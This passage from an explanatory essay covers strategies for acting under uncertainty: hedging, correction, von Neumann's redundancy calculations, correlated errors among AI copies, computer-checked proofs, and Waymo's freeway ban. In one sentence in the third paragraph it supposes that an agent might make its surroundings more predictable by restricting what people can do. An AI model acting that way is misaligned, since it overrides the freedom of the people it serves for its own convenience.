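An agent that cannot predict something may also be able to do without the prediction. It can gather more information, as Jill would by ordering a reliable enough test, or wait until the facts are clearer. It can also hedge by choosing an option that does fairly well in every case, like drug A, or by trying several options together. For example, if two delivery routes fail independently, each 1% of the time, sending a copy of a document by each route reduces the chance that neither copy arrives to 1 in 10,000. The second copy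 reduces the risk much less if one storm can close both routes.

Frequent correction can replace long forecasts. Suppose a pinball's distance from its planned path grows fivefold with each bounce. An error of 1 mm becomes 12.5 cm after three bounces. But if a player could nudge the ball back to within 1 mm of the path after every bounce, it would never be more than 5 mm off. The player would need accurate measurements and quick reactions, but wouldn't need to forecast beyond the next bounce.

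An agent can also make its surroundings more predictable. People who heat their homes do not need to forecast the temperature in the living room, and train drivers do not need to predict which way the train will turn because the rails guide it. But people are among the least predictable things around an agent, so it might reduce its own errors in an unwelcome way, by restricting what people can do.

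### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Besides acting cautiously, an agent can check its work. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how far checking can reduce errors even when every part of a machine sometimes fails.

The simplest check is a majority vote. Suppose three copies of a machine work on the same problem and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η<sup>2</sup> − 2η<sup>3</sup>, so if η is 1%, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But the part that counts the votes may fail too. If it fails with probability ε, the final result is wrong with probability

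ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η<sup>2</sup> − 2η<sup>3</sup>).

With ε also at 1%, this comes to 1.03%, so the vote gains nothing. Taking a vote on the votes would need another counter, which could also fail. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, likens the problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman. In a long calculation, voting at each stage can at least stop errors from accumulating, but only if the parts fail less than one time in six. Otherwise, the final answer drifts towards a coin toss.

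Von Neumann's design avoids relying on any single part by sending each "yes" or "no" along a bundle of many lines. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of the lines carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, further parts take majority votes among shuffled lines to bring the bundle back towards agreement. If parts fail once in 200 operations, the chance of a malfunction falls very quickly as the bundle grows.

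| Lines in the bundle | Chance of a malfunction in one operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 3% |
| 5,000 | About 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | About 3 in ten billion |
| 20,000 | About 1 in a billion billion |

Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable. The chance of an error never reaches zero, but enough redundancy makes it as small as anyone wants.

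These figures assume that parts fail independently, which von Neumann admitted was a simplification. The assumption is poor for an AI that checks its answers by consulting copies of itself. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, and half of those errors come from a flaw that all three share. A majority vote then reduces the error rate only to about 0.5%, instead of the 0.03% it would reach if all the errors were independent. Three copies of KataGo would probably all have overlooked the same ring, so a checker that works differently is more useful than another copy.

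Redundancy mainly corrects what Turing called errors of functioning. It cannot supply a missing fact, so 20,000 doctors with the same evidence as Jill would be no better able than she is to tell which drug is the cure.

### A proof and a freeway

Mathematics now has checkers that work very differently from the systems that search for proofs. A proof-checking program goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The Millennium Problem that AI solved in September 2026 came with a computer-checked proof. With such a checker, the search can be highly fallible. If each independent attempt has one chance in 1,000 of producing a correct proof, 10,000 attempts have a 99.995% chance of producing at least one. The same arithmetic made an error almost certain in ten million decisions, but here the checker discards the failures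 and keeps the success. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask.

A driverless car cannot discard its failures. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Similar incidents had happened in May, and the company's corrective steps had not prevented more. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that one car had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide.

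A self-driving car approaching a closure may have an outdated map and a poor view of the road ahead, and it has to act within seconds. It cannot safely avoid the decision by stopping, because stopping on a freeway is dangerous too. Its errors are also likely to be correlated with those of other cars. While a human driver who misreads a row of cones doesn't affect how drivers elsewhere read theirs, cars with the same software may all make the same mistake when they meet the same layout.

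Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But a fleet that errs less often than people can still share a fault serious enough to take every car off the freeway at once. Because the cars share software, one successful repair can also fix the whole fleet, though Waymo's attempt in May was evidently not enough.
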